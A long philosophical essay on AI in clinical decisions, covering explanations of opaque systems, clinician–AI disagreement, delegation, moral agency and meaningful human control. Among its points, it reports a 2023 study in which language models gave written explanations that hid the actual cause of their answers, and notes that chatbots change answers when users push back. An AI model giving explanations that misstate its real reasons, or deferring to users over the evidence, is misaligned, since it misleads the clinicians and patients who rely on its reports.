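Mattioli and Pelillo describe other critics, including Christian Herzog, who argues that trust needs justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Some of these critics also deny that hospitals must choose between accurate systems and understandable ones. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, doubts that systems can be both for tasks such as reading images, because people design understandable models around what they already know about a problem, and nobody can write down everything that makes a patch of grey pixels look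 like cancer.

### Justified belief without an explanation

London's examples show that doctors do act without explanations. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why this is permissible. Their theory is a form of reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People could trust their eyesight long before anyone understood optics. On this view, a doctor may likewise believe a reliable algorithm's output without being able to follow how the algorithm produced it.

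She still needs grounds for thinking that the algorithm is reliable. Durán and Jongsma take over four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with real observations.
- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model.
- A history of successes and failures in building and using such systems.
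- Expert knowledge: specialists judge whether the results make sense.

They would add transparency as a fifth. Their position on it is unclear, as Véliz and colleagues point out, because in one place the theory does not require transparency and in another transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient".

Durán and Jongsma distinguish a justified belief from a justified action. Suppose an algorithm correctly warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, for safety. Another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning, but it doesn't settle whether to treat at once.

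This weakens the first argument further. The man wants to know why he should have a needle in his lung. Most of the answer concerns what the biopsy could find, how often it collapses a lung and whether he would accept treatment if the biopsy found cancer. The radiologist can discuss all of that without knowing how the software works.

### The asthma pattern

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' example of the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective is a good test for both views. In the 1990s, a group that included the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained several models on the same hospital records. A neural network was the most accurate, but the researchers found the asthma rule in a readable, rule-based model. They suspected that the network had learned the same pattern, so they chose a simpler model instead.

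To see what went wrong, suppose (the numbers are invented) that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Of those with asthma, 5% die after intensive care, but 20% would die if they went home. A model that gives asthma patients a 5% risk is right about what happens to them under usual care, as London points out in its defence. But the doctors wanted to know who could safely go home, and the relevant figure for that is 20%. If they had sent asthma patients home because of the prediction, those patients would have lost the intensive care that kept their risk at 5%.

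London's remedy would have worked here, because a trial of the actual decision would have exposed the problem. However, some asthma patients in the trial would have been sent home, and some might have died before anyone saw the pattern, whereas reading the rule put no patients at risk.

Durán and Jongsma's grounds for reliability are less helpful for finding this fault. Checking the network against more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy, since those records contain the same pattern. A history of use would have revealed the fault only after patients had come to harm. Expert knowledge, the remaining ground, tells any lung doctor that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but she would recognise the fault only after finding out that the network treats asthma as protective.

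She could do so without inspecting the network's internals, by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two scores. But she would have to think of testing asthma. A readable model also shows patterns that nobody thought to look for, and I know of no argument from reliability that makes up for losing this.

In 2015, Caruana and other colleagues described a newer kind of readable model that predicted pneumonia deaths about as accurately as the opaque methods they compared it with. It also showed the asthma pattern, which doctors could correct. The records held only a few dozen facts about each patient. With data like these, a hospital may lose little or no accuracy by choosing a readable model, but with scans it may lose a lot.

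### Whether an explanation shows how the system worked

Many developers keep the opaque system and add a second program to explain it. A common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records how the opaque system's score changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The doctor then sees the features with the largest weights. Mishra calls such explanations, in some sense, the second program's "best guesses" about how the first one works.

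Durán and Jongsma think that adding a program to explain the software's output only moves the problem, because the doctor now has to trust a second program she can't follow. But this objection would count against trusting any process she can't follow, and reliabilists like them accept that such trust can be justified. She can test an explanation without understanding the program that produced it. If the explanation is that the spot's ragged edge caused the high score, an engineer can smooth the edge in the image and run the software again. If the score barely changes, the explanation was wrong. When an explaining program passes many such tests, the doctor has some reason to trust it, as she would any other reliable process.

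Even an accurate explanation of this kind may be of little use to her. A coloured patch over the spot shows which part of the image raised the score, but not whether the spot is a scar or a cancer. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* (2026) adds that these methods do not by themselves establish biological mechanisms or causes. Mattioli and Pelillo warn that an explanation that sounds right but does not match what the system did can create misplaced confidence.

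Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which makes the problem worse. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the correct option was always listed first. The models then chose the first option more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their written explanations almost never mentioned its position. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right didn't mention position either. Newer models may do better or worse, but a written explanation is still an output, and someone has to check whether it matches the process that produced the answer.

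An AI system's explanation of its advice, like a doctor's stated reasons, can be useful as a list of things to check, even if those things played no part in producing the answer.

### What to do about a peer

So the radiologist may sometimes act on an unexplained score, but in this case the score conflicts with her own opinion. Philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between epistemic peers, people who are equally likely to be right on a question, given their evidence and ability.

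Suppose two equally good radiologists study the same scan and one sees cancer where the other sees a scar. On conciliatory views, each should become less confident. On the best-known version, the equal weight view, each should give the other's opinion as much weight as her own. On steadfast views, at least one of them may keep her opinion, for example because she has in fact judged the evidence correctly. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of the philosopher Jon Matheson's work, being steadfast appeals because it lets people trust themselves, but it can turn into dogmatism or into a claim that the other person was never really a peer.

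If one party is more reliable, splitting the difference is no longer right. Suppose the question is simply whether the spot is cancer. Let s be the system's accuracy and r the radiologist's, and suppose their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

s(1 − r) / [s(1 − r) + r(1 − s)].

If the clinician and the system are each right 80% of the time, the system will be right in 50% of their disagreements, which matches the equal weight view. If the system is right 90% of the time and she is right 80%, it will be right in 69% of them. She should then lean towards the system, while remembering that she will be right in nearly a third of their disagreements.

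Sometimes the clinician doesn't need to decide how much weight to give the software's estimate. Suppose she puts the probability of cancer at 10% and the software puts it at 60%. If a biopsy is worthwhile for this patient above 5%, both estimates support it. If it is worthwhile only above 30%, the decision depends on how she weights them. Equal weights give 35%, which favours the biopsy, but giving the software only a quarter of the weight gives 22.5%, which does not.

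Clinicians and researchers disagree about whether an AI system can be a peer at all. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (2025), an interview study about detecting melanoma, some clinicians compared AI to a more expert colleague, others to a peer or a less expert colleague. Hirmiz (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of AI in Healthcare*, rejects all three comparisons and calls AI an "epistemic nudge". Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that AI is not a peer because it cannot exchange reasons, as peers can. An image reader's score, for example, does not change in response to a doctor's reasons.

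They compare this to the case of a doctor whose colleague gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before the two can discuss it. They would not allow the doctor simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. They may be right about responsibility, but the colleague's opinion is still evidence, and it would be odd if hearing it left the doctor as confident as before. A score from a reliable program is evidence in the same way.

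### The argument for deferring

Some philosophers go further and hold that a doctor should adopt the system's answer when the system is better. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, attribute a version of this view to Bjerring and Busch, who think that a doctor's duty as a believer is to follow a superior system, although they worry about what this would do to patient-centred care. The argument needs four premises:

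1. The system is more reliable than the clinician on this class of case.
2. This case belongs to the class.
3. The clinician has no relevant evidence that the system lacks.
4. The disagreement is about a fact and not about values.

Pozzi and colleagues dispute the first premise, arguing that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated. Comparisons published in 2026 have made this argument harder to maintain for diagnosis from written case files. It is more plausible for choosing treatments, where there is often no agreed right answer to score against. More generally, any comparison comes from particular hospitals, doctors and years. The factory may have closed since the study, or this radiologist may be much better than the ones in it.

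The second premise is harder to establish than it looks because, as Grove and Meehl conceded, a patient belongs to many groups. If the man had tuberculosis as a boy, the relevant figure is the software's error rate on scans with old tuberculosis scars, and the radiologist may be better than the software on those scans. Opacity is a real problem here, because if she doesn't know what the software responds to, she can't easily tell which of the man's peculiarities matter. The hospital could help her by publishing error rates for different groups of patients, which doesn't require anyone to explain the software.

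Clinicians most often dispute the third premise, because they have usually met the patient. Pozzi and colleagues stress what a doctor learns from the way a patient looks and talks, and object that Bjerring and Busch treat this knowledge as a mere excuse for not following the system. But in most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, clinicians had more information than the formula and still did no better. Extra evidence defeats the premise only if it is relevant to the question and the clinician can judge roughly how relevant it is.

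If the system accepts text, a clinician who knows a fact it lacked can often add that fact and see whether the output changes. She should do this in a new session and leave out her own opinion, because chatbots tend to change their answers when users disagree with them. If the output still conflicts with her view, the added fact is no longer a reason to ignore the output.

The fourth premise fails whenever a recommendation contains hidden values of the kind McDougall worried about. Véliz and colleagues give the example of an opaque program that recommends chemotherapy based on unknown assumptions about tolerating pain or living longer. Greater accuracy does not give a system authority over such matters. The premise is easier to satisfy if the system reports only a probability.

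When all four premises hold, the clinician should regard the system's answer as more likely to be right than her own. She should not regard it as certain, and she should be less confident in it than if she had agreed. For a decision that needs near certainty, such as removing part of a lung, her disagreement may be reason enough to do another test first.

Many official guidelines support the opposite policy, letting the clinician overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues object that these guidelines let people override a system "when necessary" without explaining when that is. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could then override a good one every time.

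### A second human opinion

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". The physician makes a diagnosis, and then the system makes its own. If the diagnoses match, she may go ahead, but if they conflict, she must ask another physician. This keeps much of the system's speed and leaves disputed cases to two people who can exchange reasons.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that agreement needs justifying too. The doctor and the system may have reached the same answer for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both may be wrong. If the rule also required a second physician when the two agree, the system would save no time.

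Agreement between a doctor and an AI system doesn't prove that they are right, but disagreement is riskier. If the system is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree in 74 cases out of 100 and are both wrong in 2 of those, or just under 3%. In the other 26 cases, one of them is certainly wrong, so it makes sense to ask a colleague to review those cases.

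The calculation fails if the doctor and the AI tend to make the same mistakes. If both are wrong in 6 cases out of 100 instead of 2, about 7% of their agreements are wrong. Agreement also means little if the doctor saw the AI's output first. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, accept that she could work backwards from the machine's diagnosis to her own. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of clinicians using AI, distinguishes "confirmation", where the AI's output matched the clinician's existing plan, from "acceptance", where the clinician had no plan and adopted the AI's. Only confirmation can count as a check, which is another reason to record the doctor's answer before she sees the output. A hospital that adopts the rule should also have a colleague review a sample of the agreements.

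It is less clear that the second physician will get the disputed cases right. She breaks the tie, so the rule is exactly as accurate on those cases as she is. In the example, always following the system would be right in 69% of them. She has to do better than that on cases that are probably harder than average, since a doctor and a good system have already disagreed about them. If the system were right 98% of the time overall, it would be right in about 92% of its disagreements with the first doctor. Few second physicians would do better, so the rule becomes harder to defend on accuracy as systems improve.

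Kempt and Nagel could reply that their main concern is having people who can answer for the diagnosis. They also limit the rule to places that have enough doctors, because the need for care outweighs this concern where there are none. Time is another limit, since a patient with a dangerous clot may be worse off waiting for a second physician, as Pozzi and colleagues point out. That physician may also suggest a third treatment.

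### A tablet missing from the record

Pozzi and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for one rule for handling disagreements, because disagreements have different sources. The clinician and the system may have different evidence or weigh the same evidence differently, or the recommendation may reflect values that the patient or clinician does not share. The clinician can respond by getting more evidence, repeating a test, changing a dose or choosing something between the two recommendations.

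Their example is a 75-year-old man with a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full course of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers to give nothing and watch the patient closely, because the patient seems stable and is worried about bleeding after a bad experience with these drugs.

Suppose he also tells her that he takes ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. He buys it at a supermarket, so it isn't in his record. Ibuprofen can make the gut bleed, and an anticoagulant increases the risk. Unlike her impression that he seems stable, this is a definite fact with a known effect, like the broken leg in Meehl's cinema example.

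The following numbers are invented. Without treatment, 5 in 100 patients like him would have another serious clot. A full course prevents 4 of these clots and causes 2 serious bleeds. A short course prevents 2 clots and causes 0.5 bleeds. Taking ibuprofen doubles the number of bleeds. The table gives the clots prevented minus the bleeds caused per 100 patients, so higher is better and watching without treatment scores zero. In the last two rows, each bleed counts three times as much as a clot, because this patient weighs them that way.

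| What the calculation includes | Full course | Short course | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record only | +2 | +1.5 | 0 |
| The record and ibuprofen | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| The record, ibuprofen and his fear of bleeding | −8 | −1 | 0 |
| The same, but he stops the ibuprofen | −2 | +0.5 | 0 |

PE-TER's recommendation is best if the patient is as the record describes him. But Dr Parker's is better for him in practice, as long as he keeps taking the tablets for his knee. A second physician who saw only the record would probably side with PE-TER, and so settle the disagreement in favour of the wrong recommendation. If Dr Parker asks whether he could take paracetamol instead, and he can, a short course becomes slightly better than either original recommendation.

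The disagreement had two sources that needed different treatment. PE-TER lacked evidence of the patient's ibuprofen use, which Dr Parker could have entered. The patient's fear of bleeding was a matter of values. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that patients can't reasonably be asked to choose between a doctor and a system when they are not equipped to assess either. That is true of the bleeding rates, but the patient knows best how much he minds a bleed. If he minded a bleed only as much as a clot and stopped the ibuprofen, the full course would again be the best choice, and Dr Parker would have good reason to follow PE-TER.

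## Which clinical decisions may be delegated

It can be wrong to let a system decide a case alone even when it is more likely than the doctor to be right. *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes the ability to decide from the power to decide. A retired surgeon may diagnose better than anyone on the ward, but she can no longer order a scan there. Moor thought that people should rely heavily on evidence of how computers perform when considering whether to give them such power. Doctors already have rules for delegating some of their own power to colleagues. These rules are a fair place to start because nobody wrote them to exclude machines.

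### What a doctor keeps when she delegates

To delegate is to give someone a task while keeping a duty to see that they do it properly. For example, a doctor whose patient is starting insulin delegates if she asks a diabetes nurse to adjust his dose every week. If she works out the dose with a calculator, she is using a tool and the decision is all hers. If she sends him to a diabetes clinic that takes over his treatment, she is referring him. If she tells him to download a dosing app but never finds out whether it suits him or what doses it gives, she has abdicated her responsibility. A more careful doctor could delegate to the same app by checking that it suits the patient and reviewing the doses it gives.

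*Delegation and referral*, guidance from the UK's General Medical Council, requires a doctor who delegates a task to be confident that the colleague has the knowledge, skills and training to do it, or will be adequately supervised. The doctor must also give clear instructions. A colleague who doubts that they can do the task safely must seek help or ask someone more experienced to take over. Each is accountable for their own part.

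Software can do well on tests of competence. A hospital can run a dosing program on 10,000 old cases before it treats anyone, far more than a nurse could be examined on. But the hospital can infer less from a good result than from a nurse's exam, because a nurse who has passed in insulin dosing will probably also notice that a patient is slurring his words, although nobody tested her on it. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* adds that a medical student with perfect marks still may not practise alone, because judgement develops over years of supervised work. This is a good reason to supervise a new system, but a weaker reason to supervise it permanently, since junior doctors eventually finish their training.

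Software works best with clear limits. If a doctor sets a maximum insulin dose of 40 units, the program will not exceed it unless the code is faulty, whereas a tired nurse might. But a nurse also respects unstated limits. If the doctor asks her to adjust a patient's insulin, she knows to call if the patient can't keep food down.

Escalating the right cases is harder than it looks. Judging by the reviewing doctors' verdicts in Utah's pilot, Doctronic's system escalated only about three-quarters of the cases it should have. Most consultants would worry about a trainee with that record, although in some of the missed cases the doctors wanted only a laboratory result.

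Answerability is the condition for delegation that no current AI system meets. The GMC tells doctors that if they delegate properly, they are not accountable for what the colleague does or fails to do. Pulse Today reported that the GMC's chief executive repeated this in a letter about physician associates, who treat patients under doctors' supervision but are not doctors. That share of the accountability passes to the associate, but none of it passes to software. A physician interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* said, "I can't really say, 'The AI did it, not me.'"

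The GMC defines delegation as asking a colleague to take responsibility for care on one's behalf, so by that wording a doctor cannot delegate to software. The wording matters less than who takes the responsibility that a colleague would have taken. The doctor could keep it, although she does not see the individual doses the software sets, or the hospital or the manufacturer could take it on. A hospital that lets software act before anyone has agreed to take responsibility for it is abdicating responsibility, however good the software is.

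### The argument that a person must decide

Some writers think that no arrangement of this kind would be enough for certain decisions. Their argument has a simple form:

1. Only a moral agent may make certain clinical decisions. A moral agent is someone who can understand moral reasons, act on them and answer for the result.
2. An AI system is not a moral agent.
3. A person must therefore make those decisions, however accurate the system becomes.

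Writing in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman accept that AI now matches or beats doctors at some diagnostic tasks. But they argue that choosing what to do next means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and that good doctors often depart from the technically correct answer. Somebody must answer for that departure. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they think a clinician owns a decision only if she still reasons about it and has a stake in how it turns out. Neither the software nor a doctor who signs forty renewals without reading them would meet that test.

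In NDTV's *Dr. ChatGPT Is Getting Remarkably Good At Diagnosing Health Problems*, Parsons describes two men, Marcus and Tomás, who are both 68 and have the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have treatment now, which risks incontinence and sexual problems, or regular monitoring, with treatment only if the cancer grows. In a study of more than 82,000 men over 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer with either option, though it spread about twice as often under monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to wait, so he chooses treatment. Tomás has advanced heart failure and once saw a friend diminished by radiotherapy. He is relieved when his doctor recommends monitoring.

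An older argument about delegation rests on Pellegrino's idea that medicine has an internal morality, meaning duties that come from its purpose rather than from law or custom. Illness makes people dependent on others' knowledge, and a person who becomes a doctor publicly promises to use that knowledge for the good of the sick. Pellegrino called this promise the "act of profession". Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that an AI system cannot make it. They say an AI system cannot justify applying a general prediction to a particular patient, respond to suffering as a call for help, or judge when a protocol should be set aside. In their view, the clinician has a duty to consult a more accurate tool but no duty to defer to it.

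Others turn the conclusion into fixed limits. *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* proposes setting "redlines" before autonomous systems spread, to mark the kinds of decision that stay under human authority whatever the system can do. *AI liability*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a framework that rules out fully autonomous care and makes a clinician the final decision-maker on every diagnosis and treatment, with more review where the risk is greater. This framework, like the physician-in-the-loop rule, would forbid IDx-DR.

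### Whether the system must be a moral agent

For today's systems, the second premise is fairly safe. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* explains it through resentment. It makes sense to resent a person who punches you, but not a cat that bites you, because the cat was never answerable to you. The article also claims that computers can never be moral agents, which is much stronger than the argument requires. The argument requires only that, at present, nobody can strike a program off a professional register or make it feel remorse.

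However, the premise does not show that a system will miss morally important facts. Omeljančiuk and colleagues tend to conflate the two claims when they write that AI cannot recognise when to suspend a protocol to protect a patient's dignity. Whether it can is a factual question, which researchers could test by giving a language model the notes of 200 dying patients, some of whom have asked for no more blood tests, and counting how often it still orders them for those patients. A program might pass that test without being blameworthy for what it does.

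The argument depends mostly on its first premise. Parsons and Rodman support it partly by claiming that a clinician who will have to answer for the result weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". She probably does, but her decisions may be better or worse for it. Doctors who fear a complaint sometimes order scans that their patients don't need. If having a stake matters because it improves decisions, it gives us no reason to prefer a clinician to a system that decides better without one. Perhaps patients are owed somebody who answers for the decision, however good it is, but then we still need to know what that person must have decided.

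Implantable defibrillators, in use since the 1980s, monitor the heartbeat from under the skin and give a shock when they detect a lethal rhythm. A cardiologist chooses the heart rates at which the device will act, and after that no moral agent decides on any particular shock. Some shocks are mistaken and painful, yet few people think a human being should decide on each one. So a life-and-death decision doesn't always need a moral agent at the moment it takes effect, and sometimes it is enough that a person answers for the policy. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* describes the physician's role with autonomous AI in this way, as authorising it beforehand and supervising it afterwards.

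Defenders of the first premise can reply that the shock is an easy case. Nearly everyone who accepts a defibrillator wants it to work, and cardiologists can state in advance when it should deliver a shock. The premise should then cover only decisions that depend on the patient's own values, or on circumstances nobody could have listed beforehand. Many of the choices Parsons and Rodman have in mind are like that, and the person accountable for the policy may have little to tell a patient who asks, "Why did you do this to me?" A cardiologist can explain why she set the device to act above 200 beats a minute, but a hospital manager who let a language model choose between surgery and monitoring could say only that its choices had generally turned out well.

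Even in the narrower range, the moral agent might be the patient. Marcus made his own choice, and he could have made it after talking to a program that set out the same figures. Tomás got a recommendation from a doctor who knew about his friend, but a program could have asked him about radiotherapy, and he might have told it about his friend. So the example shows that somebody must find out what the patient cares about, and that a doctor who has known him for years has a head start, but not that the decision was hers.

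Pellegrino's version is more defensible, because a promise to a patient differs from a good decision about him. But people keep many promises through others. A surgeon who promises to look after someone does not break her word by leaving the ward to a colleague at night. The internal morality of medicine gives a strong reason for every patient to have a person committed to his care, but a weaker reason for that person to make each decision. Where a system would decide better, commitment to the patient's good seems to favour using its answer. Omeljančiuk and colleagues concede part of this when they say that a clinician who declines a proven tool without justification fails in her responsibility. If she consults the tool and still prefers her own diagnosis, without any evidence unavailable to the tool or any difference of values to justify her choice, it is hard to see what purpose her duty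 to consult it served.

*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems* contains the stronger claim that in some decisions human moral agency is "constitutive of the act itself". This is true of some acts. A message of apology that a hospital's computer generates and sends without anyone there knowing isn't an apology, and giving consent and making a promise are similar. But a correct diagnosis from a machine is still a diagnosis, and a correct insulin dose lowers blood sugar whoever chose it. The argument would therefore reserve only a few acts for humans, most of them things people say to one another.

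Moor concluded that computers should never choose human values and goals. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this limit is impossible to keep, because values are bound up with the way computers make decisions. She is right that values cannot all be removed, because even a treatment threshold depends on a judgement of how bad a bleed is. But people can still choose the most important values deliberately and write them down where a patient or regulator could object to them, and Moor's limit is worth keeping in that weaker form.

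### The patients whom the rule leaves out

The most provocative case against insisting that a person be involved appeared in *JAMA* in August 2026. *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* argues that AI alone is likely to perform what it calls cognitive tasks, such as taking a history, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease, better than doctors with or without AI. Its reason for excluding doctors is that those who correct a superior system will mostly make its decisions worse. Its authors, who include the former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and the investor Vinod Khosla, expect superior autonomous systems to be ready for some, and perhaps much, real medical work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

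The evidence on teams supports the essay for some tasks and is thin for others, but the moral point doesn't depend on the date. In the earlier example, a reviewer's corrections raised a very accurate system's errors from 10 to about 36 in 1,000 cases. If errors of both kinds do similar harm, requiring her to review every case injures about 26 more people. Nobody will know who they are, and they are unlikely to complain, because a doctor treated each of them in the ordinary way. Patients benefit from having someone who answers for the decision, but anyone who defends the rule has to say how many such injuries that benefit justifies.

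Both sides have an interest in which decisions are delegated. Khosla's firm invests in technology companies, and co-author Neal Khosla runs an AI health company. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a framework in the same month. Under the framework, physicians must help define which tasks remain with physicians, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

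The argument for delegating a decision to an AI system is simpler when no clinician is available. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* proposes that, outside special circumstances, decision algorithms should not be used for high-stakes decisions unless they are significantly better than humans. That standard is sensible for a hospital with plenty of doctors, but in a district where half the sick never see one, a system somewhat worse than a doctor may be much better than what those people get now. Mussie notes that chronic staff shortages and the concentration of specialists in cities are a large part of AI's appeal in many African health systems.

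Suppose a doctor helps 80 of every 100 patients she sees, the AI system helps 60 of every 100, and a patient who sees neither gets no help.

| What happens | See a doctor | Use the system | Helped, per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government bans AI-only care and half the patients see a doctor | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| It allows AI-only care for the rest | 50 | 50 | 70 |
| It allows AI-only care, then stops paying for doctors | 0 | 100 | 60 |
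| It bans AI-only care and hires more doctors | 80 | 0 | 64 |

On these figures, allowing the system is better than banning it even if every doctor eventually leaves, unless a ban would push the government to hire enough doctors to see more than 75 patients in 100. A ban is unlikely to be the better choice where governments have failed to do that for decades. But in a country that is already training doctors quickly, cheap software could well tempt the finance ministry to stop the training.

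That temptation is part of the worry about two-tier care. The physician Robert Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class", and care from doctors who use AI to be the better class. Gupta warns in Hindustan Times that India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor. He would automate low-risk administration first, and expand clinical uses only after testing and auditing them on Indian patients.

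If the *JAMA* essay is right, the rich would pay extra for a doctor who made their care worse, so the objection to tiered care cannot rest only on who gets a human. The objection is strongest where the system is worse for the people who get it, for instance because its developers had little data on patients like them. It would also be unfair if a private patient who came to harm could complain to a named doctor while a village patient had only a helpline. A government could address both problems without a ban by requiring proof that the system works in that district and giving everyone the same route to redress.

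Prasad, in *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, argues that the person who comforts a patient need not be the one who decides on the treatment. This is his answer to the likely objection that the poor would lose human company, and that no accuracy figure makes up for it. He imagines AI working with a local nurse who is good with people and visits patients at home. For many patients that would be more human contact than they have now, though it assumes that someone pays the nurse.

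### Control without a decision in every case

If a person need not make every decision, we need to say what she must do instead. Many writers ask for "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people control their own actions, and arrived at two necessary conditions.

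The first is tracking, which means that the system must respond to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Being right most of the time isn't enough. One image classifier told wolves from huskies very well, but only by detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in it. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. To test for tracking, an engineer has to change what matters and see whether the output changes with it.

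The second condition is tracing. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand its capabilities and possible effects, and the same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In that case nobody has meaningful control, even though no one intends misuse.

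On this account, a person can be in control without deciding each case or being nearby. Designers can also make tracking easier by simplifying the surroundings, for example by giving a separate lane to a self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists.

UpDoc, the insulin app that works within a clinician's settings, is a good test case. It can also withhold advice or tell the patient to get help. It plainly tracks some of the reasons that matter, since higher readings lead to more insulin, but whether it tracks others is less certain. For example, if a patient takes a short course of steroid tablets, his blood sugar rises and the app raises his dose. When he stops the tablets he needs less insulin, and the higher dose could make his blood sugar dangerously low. An app tracks this reason only if it prompts the patient to report new medicines or responds very quickly to falling readings. If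 it does neither, the clinician can do the equivalent of building a separate lane by pausing the app during the steroids or not offering it to patients who often need them.

Tracing could fail in the same way as with the weapon. The engineers know where the dosing logic is weak but assume that a clinician is monitoring each patient. The clinician knows she is responsible for her patient, but she did not change the default settings and thinks the app is more capable than it is. The remedy is for a named clinician to learn how the app fails, choose the settings for this patient and check his readings every week or two.

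With that in place, it seems that doctors may delegate dose adjustments. Parsons and Rodman could accept this, because the judgement about risk is made when choosing the target. For a frail woman of 85 who lives alone, a doctor might choose a higher target to avoid night-time lows, and the daily doses only implement that choice. A wrong dose usually shows up in the next day's readings, but a very large one may not leave time for correction, which is why the maximum matters. Requiring a clinician for every dose would also harm patients, because no clinic can ring each of them daily and many would stay on the wrong dose for months.

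The phrase "meaningful human control" will not settle such cases by itself, because people mean different things by it. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a literature review, found no consistent view of what it requires. Tracing came up in 17 of the publications and tracking in 12. Omeljančiuk and colleagues use the phrase in a stricter sense. They say that only a clinician can judge whether using a system is appropriate for a particular patient, and only in the encounter with that patient. By that standard, an app that changes doses at home between appointments is hard to defend.

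### Sending a patient home

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios that he did not think anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. A patient who has already spent nine hours in the waiting room might want that if the alternative were to keep waiting.

A woman of 58 has chest pain, but her heart tracing and blood tests are normal. Based on her risk score, her chance of a heart attack in the next month is 0.5%. If the department sends home 1,000 people like her, about five will have a heart attack within that month, whether a doctor or a program discharges them. Whoever set the cut-off for discharge has already accepted those five heart attacks.

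A hospital can delegate the risk estimate to an AI system if it has tested the system on its own patients. But a safe discharge also depends on things the score leaves out, such as whether the patient lives alone or would be reluctant to call an ambulance a second time. A program could ask about both, though she may not answer frankly. Her own view of the risk matters too, since some patients would accept a 0.5% risk to sleep in their own bed and others would not. Mistaken discharges are also hard to detect, because a patient who should have stayed may collapse at home or go to another hospital. The department would have to follow patients up to find out how good its system is.

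A reasonable arrangement would let the system clear patients for discharge if they belong to a group that senior doctors have defined narrowly. A nurse would talk to each patient before discharge and could stop it. A consultant would be accountable for the rule and review every case in which a patient came back. This falls short of what Parsons and Rodman ask for, because no clinician weighs up each patient's risk. But it does give the patient someone who is accountable for the decision, and it might shorten the wait for sicker patients.

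Meaningful human control would not protect a patient from a bad rule. Suppose that managers raise the cut-off to 3% because they need the beds. The system responds to their reasons and they know exactly what it does, so both conditions for meaningful human control are met, at least if the managers' reasons are the ones that count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad goals.

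### Switching off a ventilator

Another example is a woman who has been unconscious on a ventilator for two weeks after a cardiac arrest. Her doctors need to know how likely she is to wake and what she would have wanted. Someone then has to decide whether to stop life support.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would want. First Things' *Letting Computers Decide Who Lives and Who Dies?* reports a study in which people predicted a loved one's wishes in hypothetical situations and were right 68% of the time. An extremely crude formula, which assumed that people want treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering awareness, was right about 78% of the time. This supports using a machine even to predict a patient's wishes, and it gives families reason to be less sure of their own predictions.

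But the formula does well because most people want similar things. It gives the same answer for every patient with the same prognosis, so it ignores everything else about this woman. If she told her daughter last year that she would never want to live in a nursing home, that remark is better evidence of her wishes than the formula's answer. A system trained on her messages and records might pick up such remarks, and its predictions would deserve consideration.

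A program's prediction that a patient will not wake is hard to check if doctors withdraw treatment because of it. The patient then dies, which makes any mistake irreversible and makes the prediction look correct even if the patient would have woken. The program could be wrong about a fifth of these patients and still have a perfect record. The hospital therefore cannot easily establish the competence that the GMC asks for unless it studies patients who stayed on treatment despite such a prediction.

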